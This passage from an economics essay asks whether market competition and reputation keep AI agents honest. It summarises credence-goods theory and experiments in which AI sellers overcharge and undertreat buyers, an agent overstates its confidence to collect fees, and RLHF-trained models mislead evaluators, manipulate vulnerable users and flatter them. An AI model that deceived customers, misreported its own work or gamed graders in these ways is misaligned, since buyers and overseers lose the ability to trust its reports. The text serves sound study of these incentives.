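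Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite some evidence that this matters. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Another study found that a 10% rise in the number of surgeons per head went with about 3% more operations, other things being equal, which is some evidence against the idea that more sellers means more honest ones. The Swiss gap is what one would expect if sellers treat knowledgeable buyers better, but it isn't a clean measure of fraud, because doctors' families may need less surgery for other reasons.

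Still, Dulleck and Kerschbamer set out conditions under which competition removes the fraud in these markets at no cost. In their model, a customer has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. An expert diagnoses the problem and recommends a cheap or an expensive treatment. The expensive treatment solves either problem, while the cheap one solves only the minor problem. Afterwards the customer can see whether the problem is gone, but not whether the cheap treatment would have been enough.

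Suppose an AI agent offers to repair a failing web service. A minor repair costs the agent's developer $20 and a complete rebuild costs $200. If the developer charges $30 for the repair and $260 for the rebuild, it earns $10 on the repair and $60 on the rebuild, so the agent has a reason to recommend a rebuild every time. If it charges $50 and $230 instead, it earns $30 either way and gains nothing by lying. Customers who understand this will avoid the first price list, and developers who want customers will adopt the second. A developer that adds the same percentage to the cost of every hour of computing has the first kind of price list, because it earns more on longer jobs.

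The result requires all customers to face the same odds of a major problem and to value a solution equally. Customers must also have the expert who diagnoses the problem do the work, and they must either be able to verify which treatment the expert provided or have legal protection against getting one that is too weak. With that protection, a flat fee for a working service would also be enough, because the expert would then have no reason to exaggerate the problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also assume that experts tell the truth when lying brings them no profit.

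Much software work comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because the customer can compare the code before and after and see whether the service runs. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that every earlier study in the field assumed either verification or liability, so the theory offered little insight into markets with neither.

It also uses a narrower idea of a credence good than the one that matters for research reports or forecasts. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a laboratory test of the theory by Dulleck et al., distinguishes two definitions. In the one it uses, buyers don't know what they need but can tell how well the result serves them. In the other, buyers know what they want but can't observe whether they got it, as with organic food or tuna caught without harming dolphins. Honest reports often fit the second definition, because the customer knows it wants the truth about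 what the agent did, but a false report can look the same as a true one for years.

### Effort goes where buyers can measure it

Competition can also reduce honesty. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 how this happens with employees who have several duties. If an employer can measure only some duties and pays more for those, workers shift effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

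A developer faces a similar choice. Its engineers can work on getting agents to finish more tasks, which buyers can measure, or to report failures accurately, which buyers mostly can't. The more the developer's revenue depends on the completion rate, the more engineers it assigns to raising that rate. An employer can reduce this effect by paying a fixed salary, but a competitive market has no easy equivalent, because each developer's income depends on what buyers can compare.

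However, the two kinds of work don't always compete. An agent that recognizes its own failures can try again and finish more tasks. In those cases, buyers who pay only for finished work will also get somewhat better reports. The conflict remains for failures the agent can't repair, because its completion rate will be higher if it hides them than if it admits them.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around the gap between what people can measure and what they want. They compare the cost of having an agent do a task with the cost of having a person check it. In their simplest version, these are

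$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K}, \qquad c_H(i) = \frac{w\,t(i)}{S}.$$

Here *i* ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. In the checking cost, *w* is the checker's wage, *S* is the checker's experience, and *t*(*i*) is how long it takes to find out how the task turned out. This may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a bad investment in a start-up.

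Agents take over a task when the cost of automating it, *c*ᴀ, falls below the human wage. People can afford to check the result when the cost of checking, *c*ʜ, is below a budget that depends on the stakes. These two limits divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper for an agent | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Cheaper for a person | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

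As computing grows, AI can automate more tasks, but nothing comparable makes those tasks easier to check. Checking gets easier only if people gain experience or find out sooner whether the work was right. Catalini and colleagues expect experience to shrink, because agents will take over the routine work on which junior staff learn to spot mistakes. Employing better experts may not make checking cheaper either, since their wages can rise faster than the time they save. The early success of chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code fits the model, because users can judge that kind of output in seconds.

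Slow feedback weakens reputation in the same way as a low chance of detection. In the original reputation model, a premium of $1.50 a task kept a seller honest if customers bought once a year and discovered any cheating by the next purchase. By the same reasoning, the premium would have to be about $19 if they took ten years to discover it.

Catalini and colleagues argue that an AI checker is likely to share the blind spots of the agent it checks, so companies that use AI to check AI work would see more approved work without getting more correct work. This could be a serious problem, but they assume that the errors are strongly correlated and don't estimate how large the problem is. They also describe tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as mathematical proofs, where a buyer can rely on the result without understanding how the agent found it.

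### Why a sensible company skips the check

A company in the Runaway Risk Zone could keep giving the work to people. Catalini and colleagues argue that it often won't, and that this can be a rational decision. In their model, a company chooses its checking budget *B* to minimize

$$C(B) + \ell\,(1-\tau)\,[1-s(B)]\,L.$$

*C*(*B*) is what the company spends on checking, *L* is the amount of work it gives to agents, *s*(*B*) is the share of that work it verifies, and *τ* measures how well the agents are aligned, with 1 meaning perfectly. The term *ℓ* measures how much of the damage from unverified work the company has to pay for. The company's incentive to check falls toward zero as *ℓ* does.

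In the database move described at the start, the company was better off skipping the $3,000 check and accepting an expected loss of $2,500. Suppose a failure would also cost the company's customers $30,000, which raises the total expected loss to $4,000. The check is then worth doing for the company and its customers combined, but the company still compares $3,000 with its own expected loss of $2,500 and skips it. A law that made the company pay its customers' losses would reverse the decision.

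So unchecked work is not always a market failure. If the company bore the whole loss, skipping a $3,000 check against a $2,500 risk would be good management. Society is harmed by the part of the loss that falls on outsiders, and by buyers who underestimate the risk because they have never seen such a loss happen. Catalini and colleagues are convincing about the incentive, but their forecast that the dangerous zone will keep growing rests largely on the assumption that computing expands without limit while human ability to check doesn't.

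They expect a lemons market here too. If buyers can't tell carefully checked work from reckless work, the cheaper reckless work will drive out the rest. They propose that sellers accept liability, so that a customer buys an insured result instead of an agent. This resembles the legal protection in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model. Liability would give developers a strong reason to be careful, and a developer that knew its agents were bad would have to charge more for the insurance. But an insurer pays only when someone establishes that the work was bad, so the arrangement still depends on detecting bad work.

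### Reputation under a name that is easy to replace

A seller caught cheating can sometimes start again under a new identity. *Tempting the Agent* models agents that trade under identities with no verified owner, as some blockchain systems allow. Agents with better scores and longer records get more business. In each period, an agent either serves its customers honestly for a fee or takes part of the money they have entrusted to it, then restarts with almost no reputation.

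In the paper's standard example, an honest agent earns a fee of 6% of the business it handles, and an agent that cheats can take 70%. An agent that handles $10,000 per period therefore earns $600 honestly or $7,000 by cheating. The paper derives explicit formulas for the limiting case in which reputation changes very slowly. If the agent values the next period at 95% of the present one, the honest income is worth $600/0.05, or $12,000, which is more than it would gain by cheating. At 90%, the honest income is worth only $6,000, so cheating is more profitable.

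In that second case, a better reputation makes things worse. An agent that handles $100,000 gains $10,000 by cheating, compared with $1,000 for the smaller agent. More generally, if *θ* is the share a cheat can take, *f* the fee and *β* the weight on the next period, temptation grows with reputation whenever

$$\theta(1-\beta) > f.$$

So a long record of good service is reassuring only if the agent is patient enough. With these fees, the threshold is a *β* of about 0.91.

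Those sums leave out what the cheat earns after starting again. Suppose new identities are free and each one attracts $400 of business in its first period. An agent with a *β* of 0.95 could take $280 from new customers in every later period, which is worth $5,320 today. Adding the original $7,000 gives $12,320, slightly more than the $12,000 from honest work. An entry fee of $280 per identity would remove the profit from repeated theft. The market could also require agents to deposit money that they forfeit if they cheat, although this would also raise the cost of honest work.

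Forcing an agent that cheats to take a new identity can deter cheating more than making it keep the old one. An agent that keeps its identity gets a lower score, but its long record still brings in business, whereas an agent that has to start again loses both the score and the record. In the paper's numerical tests, cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when agents that cheated were forced to restart.

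The model describes something close to theft, which customers notice at once. An agent that quietly skips its checks may never need to change its name, because its reputation stays good.

### Pooling what customers notice

Most of these calculations concern a single buyer, and optimists can again point out that a developer sells the same model to many. If each of 500 customers has an independent 1% chance of noticing the fault, the chance that at least one does is

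$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

If that customer tells the others and they all leave, the developer is almost certain to be caught, and the markup needed to keep it honest falls from 6.66 back to about 0.19. For a popular product, this holds even if each customer is much less likely to notice. When each has only a 0.01% chance of noticing, about 46,000 customers are enough for a 99% chance that at least one will.

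This is the optimists' best answer, and it is probably right for some faults. If an agent regularly deleted files and denied it, some customer would have a backup and a log, and the story would spread. In such cases, competition among large developers works much better than the single-buyer calculation suggests.

But the news has to reach other buyers. A company that finds wrong dates in its new database may blame the old database or its own engineer. If it does trace the fault to the agent, it may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or to protect confidential data. If one in ten customers who notice the fault traces it correctly, and one in ten of those says so in public, the chance that other buyers learn of it from 500 customers drops from 99% to 5%. A very large customer base can make up for this, but a specialized agent for hospitals or insurers may never have one. Reporting also mainly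 helps other companies, including competitors. Catalini and colleagues make a similar point about checking in general. Each company bears the full burden of its own checking while others share the benefit, so companies do too little of it.

Pooling complaints works less well for occasional errors than for a fault that affects every user. In the example with 500 users and 1% detection, a careful seller makes mistakes in 10% of answers and a careless one in 20%. Users will notice about one error every two periods from the careful seller and one every period from the careless one. The chance of at least one complaint in a period is 39% for the careful seller and 63% for the careless one, so buyers who leave at the first complaint will often punish the wrong firm. After twenty periods, the counts are about 10 and 20, which distinguish the sellers much more reliably. But somebody has to collect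 those counts, along with the number of tasks each agent performed. Catalini and colleagues recommend incident registries and audited records of what agents did, which would make this possible.

The calculation also assumes that customers notice faults independently. An average detection rate of 1% could mean that each customer has a 1% chance of noticing any given fault, in which case 500 customers would find nearly all the faults. It could also mean that one fault in a hundred is obvious to everybody and the rest are invisible to everybody, in which case customers would find only 1% of the faults, however many customers there were. Customers who rely on similar tests, read the same kind of report and lack the same expertise are likely to be somewhere between these extremes. The developer will hear about the obvious faults and fix them, but will have no commercial reason to look for the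 others.

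## Market experiments with human and AI sellers

In theory, repair shops and other expert sellers treat customers honestly if customers can verify which treatment they received, or if the law protects them against a treatment too weak to fix the problem. Dulleck et al. tested this in a laboratory with 936 students, who traded treatments for imaginary problems. The students took part for about an hour and a half and earned 14 euros on average.

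The students played 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each round, a buyer had either a big problem or a small one, with equal odds, and only the seller found out which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and solved both kinds. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and buyers decided whether to trade. Buyers who traded had to accept the treatment the seller chose and pay for it whether or not it worked. They earned 10 points if it did. Buyers who didn't trade got 1.6 points.

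Sellers could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), giving the expensive one for a small problem (overtreatment), or billing for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one (overcharging).

Dulleck et al. tested 16 versions of a market by switching four features on or off. Liability forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem. Verifiability forced them to charge the price of the treatment they gave. With reputation, buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before, but they never learned how other buyers had fared. With competition, buyers saw the prices of all four sellers and picked one. Without it, the computer paired each buyer with a seller.

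| Safeguard | Market | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Possible gains realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neither feature | 45% | 53% | 6% | 18% |
| None | Reputation | 63% | 56% | 6% | 27% |
| None | Competition | 73% | 73% | 8% | 13% |
| None | Both | 85% | 64% | 10% | 14% |
| Verifiability | Neither feature | 50% | 60% | 5% | 16% |
| Verifiability | Reputation | 60% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
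| Verifiability | Competition | 88% | 53% | 13% | 34% |
| Verifiability | Both | 93% | 36% | 19% | 46% |
| Liability | Neither feature | 82% | n/a | 3% | 84% |
| Liability | Reputation | 76% | n/a | 8% | 72% |
| Liability | Competition | 99% | n/a | 6% | 92% |
| Liability | Both | 98% | n/a | 13% | 96% |

Undertreatment is the share of big problems that got the cheap treatment, and overtreatment is the share of small problems that got the expensive one. The last column shows gains above what people would have earned by staying out of the market. Markets with both liability and verifiability did about as well as those with liability alone.

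Without any of the four features, 13 of the 48 sellers (27%) gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although selfish sellers would be expected to cheat every time and buyers to stay away. Another 13 gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price every time. After a treatment that worked, 57% of buyers traded again, compared with 32% after undertreatment. Buyers couldn't recognize the seller who had cheated them, so they were mostly punishing other sellers.

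Competition brought many more buyers into the market but did not make sellers more honest. Undertreatment rose, though the rise could be due to chance. Low prices help explain this. In the competitive market without safeguards, sellers who found a buyer had posted an average price of 5.7 points for the expensive treatment, which cost them 6, so an honest seller lost money on every big problem at that price. By shopping for lower prices, these buyers had removed the premium that keeps sellers honest in Klein and Leffler's theory.

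Reputation also did little in the market without safeguards. Overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment did not change. Dulleck et al. contrast this with earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, in which reputation had a large effect. Buyers in those earlier experiments always discovered cheating. In Dulleck et al.'s market, a seller who gave everybody the cheap treatment went unnoticed whenever the problem was small, which was half the time.

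The version that combined verifiability, reputation and competition is the closest to the market that optimists about AI agents have in mind, because buyers could see what a seller had done, remember it and switch to another. Undertreatment fell to 36%, compared with 60% under verifiability alone, and the market realized almost three times as much of the possible gain. This supports the optimists, but the gain was still only about half of what liability achieved.

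Liability was perfect in the laboratory because the software removed the option of leaving a problem unsolved, so nobody had to detect a failure or prove it in court. Dulleck et al. point out that outside the laboratory, proving a failure is often expensive or impossible, for example when a patient says that the pain is still there.

### AI sellers in the same market

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, into a single-round version of this market with four competing sellers. Erlei used a sentence in the instructions to give each AI seller one of three objectives: to maximize only its own payoff, to care only about fairness between itself and the buyer, or to maximize the total payoff of both. In a fourth version, the instructions included no objective.

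When AI models played both buyers and sellers, no buyer approached a seller who wasn't liable in any of the 40 simulated markets for each combination of rules and objectives. With liability, every buyer traded. The buyers' caution was mostly justified. Without liability, sellers with a selfish objective or no objective intended to cheat, and they set prices too high to compensate buyers for the risk. Competition among four sellers of the same service neither pushed prices down nor led them to offer price lists that removed the reason to cheat, though it should have done one or the other.

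Human sellers were much more honest in the same single-round game, although they would never meet their customers again. About 30% of them intended to cheat at least one buyer, and they overcharged in only 15% to 20% of their choices. Buyers trusted them accordingly, and two thirds approached a human seller even without any safeguard.

Erlei then paired human buyers with AI sellers that had the selfish objective. Without safeguards, between 44% and 50% of buyers approached an AI seller, compared with 66% for human sellers. The AI sellers always gave the cheap treatment and billed for the expensive one. Each group of four buyers earned between −0.8 and 3.6 points in total from AI sellers, depending on what data the model had seen, compared with 7.4 from human sellers. The sellers' combined earnings rose from 3.2 points to between 5.2 and 10. Some buyers saw a reason for distrust and stayed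 away, as the optimists' argument requires, but the dishonest AI sellers still earned more than the mostly honest human sellers.

One result undermines the theory that equal profits on both treatments keep a seller honest under verifiability. When Erlei gave the AI seller 300 records of human trades, it posted prices of 4 and 8, which left a profit of 2 points either way. These prices reassured buyers, who approached it as often as they approached human sellers. The model had picked up a pricing habit that is a sign of honesty in people, but it gave every buyer who approached it the cheap treatment.

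### Letting buyers see the objective

Erlei's last experiment let human sellers do the job themselves or hand it to the AI model, and a large majority handed it over. When sellers could also choose the model's objective, they most often chose selfishness or maximizing the total payoff, while about 20% chose fairness.

Some buyers could see which objective each seller had chosen. In the market without safeguards, this raised the share of buyers who traded from 66% to 80%, and the market's income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum. Selfish AI sellers attracted 53% of buyers when the objectives were hidden, partly because they charged less, but only 11% when buyers could see the objectives. The share of buyers who went to AI sellers that maximized the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%.

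Market selection worked here as the optimists hope, with buyers moving quickly and in large numbers to the sellers who would treat them well, even without legal protection. Showing the objective also hurt sellers who could not choose it. When every AI seller had to be selfish and buyers knew this, participation fell from 70% to 56%, and many of the remaining buyers switched to human sellers.

But the buyers read the actual instruction, which Erlei guaranteed was true. The sellers didn't know that anybody might see it, so they had no reason to choose an objective to impress buyers, whereas a company selling AI agents would know. Erlei expects that without regulation consumers would mostly not find such disclosures credible, because a selfish seller also has reason to claim a generous objective. Sellers in the experiment also had an incentive to hide their AI's objective. Without safeguards,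 they earned the most (1.9 points each) when their AI was selfish and buyers couldn't see its objective, compared with 1.5 points when they chose the objective and buyers could see it.

An agent that truly has a generous objective may still make false statements. In the simulations with liability, AI sellers told to maximize the total payoff overcharged 92% of the time. A false bill moves money from buyer to seller and leaves the total unchanged, so the instruction gave the model no reason to avoid one. A buyer who wants truthful reports needs an agent whose objective includes truthfulness.

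### Sixteen rounds between AI agents

Sellers cannot build a reputation in a single round. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the AI simulations with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and added 16-round markets. AI models played every buyer and seller.

The single-round results largely agree with the earlier ones. Sellers with a selfish objective or no objective intended to cheat, instructions to care about the buyer removed most of the cheating, and liability brought every buyer into the market. But the GPT-5.1 buyers were easier to tempt with a low price. Under verifiability, they all approached sellers who charged 4 and 7, who therefore earned more from the cheap treatment. A buyer who expects the cheap treatment every time gains only 1 point on average from such an offer, less than the 1.6 points for staying out. They all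 avoided sellers who charged 5 and 9. Those prices should have signalled honesty, but these sellers would have cheated them too.

Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and increased trade, which it had failed to do in one round. When sellers were selfish, nearly all buyers were trading by the fourth round. But without safeguards, selfish sellers still undertreated practically every buyer with a big problem, compared with 73% undertreatment by the competing students in 2011, or 64% when buyers could recognize individual sellers. The AI buyers paid about 4 points for a treatment that solved only small problems, and they kept coming back. They also mostly chose the cheapest seller, so an AI seller with any customers typically had about three of the four buyers, twice as many as in the human markets.

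The effect of reputation depended on the sellers' objectives. When sellers had no stated objective, letting buyers recognize them cut undertreatment from nearly 100% to 87% and raised the buyers' total income from 103 to 184 points. When sellers were selfish, the same change cut the buyers' income from 160 to 55 points, less than the 102 they could have had by never trading. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers didn't use what they knew to discipline sellers. The argument for honest agents relies on buyers switching when they have evidence of failure, and these buyers had that evidence but didn't switch.

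The sellers' objective mattered far more than the rules. Sellers told to care about fairness or the total payoff rarely undertreated buyers, and their markets realized between 75% and 95% of the possible gains. But without safeguards, sellers who maximized the total payoff priced so low that they lost about a point per round, while sellers with no objective earned about two. Treating buyers decently raised sellers' earnings only under verifiability, where buyers could see which treatment they had received and fair sellers earned somewhat more than selfish ones.

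In each of these simulated markets, every seller had the same objective, so fair sellers never competed against selfish ones. The simulations therefore can't show which would have driven out the other. Erlei's experiment with visible objectives did test this, and the honest sellers won.

Both studies had to supply a profit motive because an AI model isn't paid for its work. In a real market, the developer or the company using the agent gets the money and passes the motive to the agent through instructions or training. The experiments are therefore most informative about companies that build sales or advice agents on somebody else's model, since these companies can quickly write a selfish instruction, and many of Erlei's human sellers chose to write one. They are less informative about what a large developer would train its own model to do.

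The cheating by sellers without an objective may be less worrying than it first looks, although nobody had asked for it. The instructions told the model to pretend to be a participant, find a strategy for the game and remember that it had no legal duty to solve the buyer's problem. The model may well have treated this as a puzzle about how to win. When Erlei told the model that real people would gain or lose money, it still cheated, but in that experiment it also had the selfish objective.

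### An agent paid to sound confident

Honest agents also have to report how sure they are before they begin. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines whether an agent that earns a fee for every delegated task would report this honestly.

Suppose a finished task is worth $100 to a user. She can do it herself with effort worth $50, or pay an agent $10 to try. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It knows whether the task is easy or hard, and it tells her that its confidence is either high or low. She is better off delegating if the chance of success is above 60%, so she wants to delegate every easy task and no hard one. The agent keeps the fee whether it succeeds or fails. If she does the task herself, she doesn't learn whether the agent would have succeeded.

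The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able or weak. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most money over two rounds. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a weak one finds 20% easy.

Suppose strategic agents also reported truthfully, and the user knew this. High confidence would then always mean an easy task. Since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway, she would attribute any failure to bad luck rather than dishonesty. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed. If it admitted low confidence, it would lose the fee and look weak, because weak agents get more hard tasks. The agent does better by lying, so truthful reporting can't be an equilibrium.

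A user who understands this may still delegate. Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or weak. Even if strategic agents always claim high confidence, the task has a 62% chance of success after such a claim, just above her threshold for delegating. If the task then fails, her belief that the agent is honest drops from 50% to 13%, and she stops delegating.

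Here reputation has some force. Let *δ* be the weight the agent puts on this round's fee and 1 − *δ* its weight on the next. A false claim earns the fee now but fails 85% of the time, which costs the agent the next fee. When one failure is enough to lose the user's trust, the agent makes the false claim every time if

$$\delta > 0.85\,(1-\delta),$$

which holds when *δ* is above about 0.46. A more patient agent lies on only some of its hard tasks. It never stops altogether, because if it did, users would go back to blaming failures on bad luck. And if the user trusts the agent so much that one failure won't change her mind, it lies every time, however patient it is. Trust makes failures easier to excuse, so the agents with the best reputations have the most freedom to exaggerate.

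The model also implies that honest agents earn less as long as users delegate whenever an agent reports high confidence. An honest able agent earns a fee on 80% of tasks and an honest weak agent on 20%, while a strategic agent that always claims high confidence earns a fee on every task. Weak agents, whose claims deserve the least trust, therefore have the most to gain from overstating their confidence.

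### What the AI model did

Arghal and colleagues then used gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download in 2025, as the agent. They told it the true chance of success on each task, so any false report came from the incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. Across 4,000 trials covering 100 combinations of user beliefs and *δ*, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It rarely understated its chances on easy tasks.

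The instructions encouraged this. They described the agent as strategic and highly able, told it to choose its report to maximize its total payoff, and stated that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. A model that follows such instructions is doing roughly what it was asked to do, so its honesty on 44% of hard tasks could be just as surprising. The rate of false confidence also varied with the wording, from 56% to 86% across the versions of the instructions that Arghal and colleagues used to measure it.

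The model made some of its truthful reports because it misjudged the user. In cases where an agent should, in theory, always lie, the model lied 72% of the time. When the user was certain to accept a confident claim, the model put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average. It also treated its reputation as at risk when one failure couldn't have damaged it. A model with the same instructions and a better understanding of users would presumably lie more.

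The incentive also affected reports on real work. Arghal and colleagues gave the same model multiple-choice mathematics questions, once plainly and once inside the game, without telling it how likely it was to be right. Its average stated confidence rose from 82% to 86% in the game, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%, for reasons the experiments didn't establish. The reports also became less useful because the model's confidence differed less between right and wrong answers. The gap was 29 percentage points when the model was asked plainly and 14 points in the game. More than half of its reports in the game claimed complete certainty.

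### Why a wiser user can't recover most of the loss

To estimate the losses from dishonest reports, Arghal and colleagues compared a user whose agent always reports truthfully with one who believes the measured reports. The trusting user lost 68% of the possible gains from delegation. A user who knew exactly how often the model lied and had correct beliefs about the mix of agents could recover only 29% of that loss. No user could recover the other 71%, which was about 48% of all the possible gains.

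In one round of the example, an honest able agent is worth $20 a task to the user, because she gains $25 on each of the 80% of tasks that are easy. If the agent lies at the measured rate, a confident claim still means a 76% chance of success, so she should accept it even if she knows about the lying. But she loses $45 on each hard task she hands over, which lowers her average gain to less than $15. She can't avoid these losses because the agent's report doesn't distinguish the hard tasks from the easy ones.

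When a weak agent makes a confident claim, it has only a 36% chance of success. A user who believes such claims loses about $15 a task compared with working alone. A wiser user stops hiring the agent and avoids that loss, but gives up the $5 a task that an honest weak agent would have brought her. If all agents are strategic, a trusting user does better hiring one than working alone only if at least 64% of them are able.

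Arghal and colleagues calculated these costs with a simulated user. They measured only the first round and assumed that the agent would always claim high confidence in the second, as theory predicts. They also assumed that weak agents lie as often as able ones. In a smaller test, the model lied somewhat less when they told it that it was weak, so the estimate is probably a little too high.

The fee is the most obvious thing to change. Refunding it after a failure wouldn't be enough in this model, because the agent would still keep $10 on the 15% of hard tasks that succeeded. If the developer had to pay the user $12 for each failure, a false claim would lose the developer 20 cents on average, while a true claim on an easy task would still earn $8.20. Setting reputation aside, honest reporting would then be more profitable. But $12 would be enough only because the user in the game sees every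 failure. If she noticed one failure in ten, the payment would have to be about $118.

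## Experiments on what training for approval produces

The dishonest AI sellers in those market experiments were mostly following a sentence or two of instructions, which a company can rewrite in a minute. Training, by contrast, changes the model itself. If the easiest way to make an agent seem honest is to make it honest, as optimists assume, a developer who trains agents to win customers' approval should end up with honest ones.

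Developers usually train models for approval with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes several answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer or press a thumbs-up button. Asking people about millions of answers would cost too much, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their verdicts, and uses the predictions as scores in training. The developer can also use sales figures instead of ratings, by generating several pitches for each product, keeping the ones that win customers and training the model to write more like them.

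None of these steps compares an answer with the truth. Suppose an agent has failed at a job and can either admit it or claim success. If raters approve of 30% of admitted failures but miss 60% of false claims, claiming success wins approval twice as often, so training makes the agent do it more. If raters missed only 20%, training would favour admitting the failure.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that raters' random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. If raters recognize every false claim but press the wrong button 10% of the time, they approve 10% of false claims and 34% of admitted failures, so honesty still earns more approval. But if raters never look at the dates in a database, they will approve every false claim about dates, and the model will learn to make them.

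AI graders can have the same weakness. A grader that accepts an agent's account without checking the logs rewards the report rather than the work, according to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest that rewards for apparent completion may help explain why agents claim to have read files they never opened, though they didn't test this.

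### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after this kind of training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

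Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions, one based on general chatbot ratings and one on people's verdicts about similar arguments. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because the students usually wrote only two or three simple tests themselves.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
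|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their tests, and some of these programs passed every test a student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

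Later work undermined a large part of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software cut the stories off so early that the model lacked the information to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward model never saw the stories. When the researchers gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, training raised the language model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did this only for the reward based on general ratings, and they didn't repeat the test with human evaluators. The programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but nobody has rerun it with the full ones.

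The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence about a narrower case, in which the model can't find the right answer and the grader can't recognize it, so the model can score well only by being persuasive. Customers may create this case when they delegate work that is too hard for the agent to do and for them to check.

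Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval gives models a reason to mislead, and other experiments found that it can make them do so. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised satisfaction but also made empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims more common. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. This weakens the hope that a large customer base will expose a bad agent, because 98% of the customers would have had nothing to report.

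### Training to win customers and voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. An OpenAI model simulated twenty people, who each compared two messages, explained their thoughts and picked one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In the version shown here, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought.

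The second and third columns of numbers below show the share of messages with false claims before and after training. The gain is how far a trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

| Setting and model | Gain in win rate | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
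| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

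The increases look larger when reported as relative changes. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training methods. The 14% rise is Llama's, from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three extra misleading pitches in a thousand. That is less than the variation between repeated measurements of the untrained model. Qwen made more false claims in its sales pitches, but its sales hardly changed. Success and deception rose together most clearly for Qwen on social media, where false claims nearly tripled. Llama also won more often on social media but became more truthful.

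The choice of audience also affected the results. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, income and education. The models again learned to win. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18%, but false claims in elections didn't rise.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, which makes the simulated gain in sales more believable. But neither the real nor the simulated audience received a product, so nobody could discover that the case wasn't silicone, return it and warn others. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more and penalize invented claims. Their experiment shows what happens when developers train on the decision to buy, but the optimists' argument depends mainly on what customers do after using the product.

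### People like being told they are right

Sycophancy is a harder case for the optimists, because customers can be satisfied with it long after the purchase. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 11 leading models about personal problems. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When the questions came from an online forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

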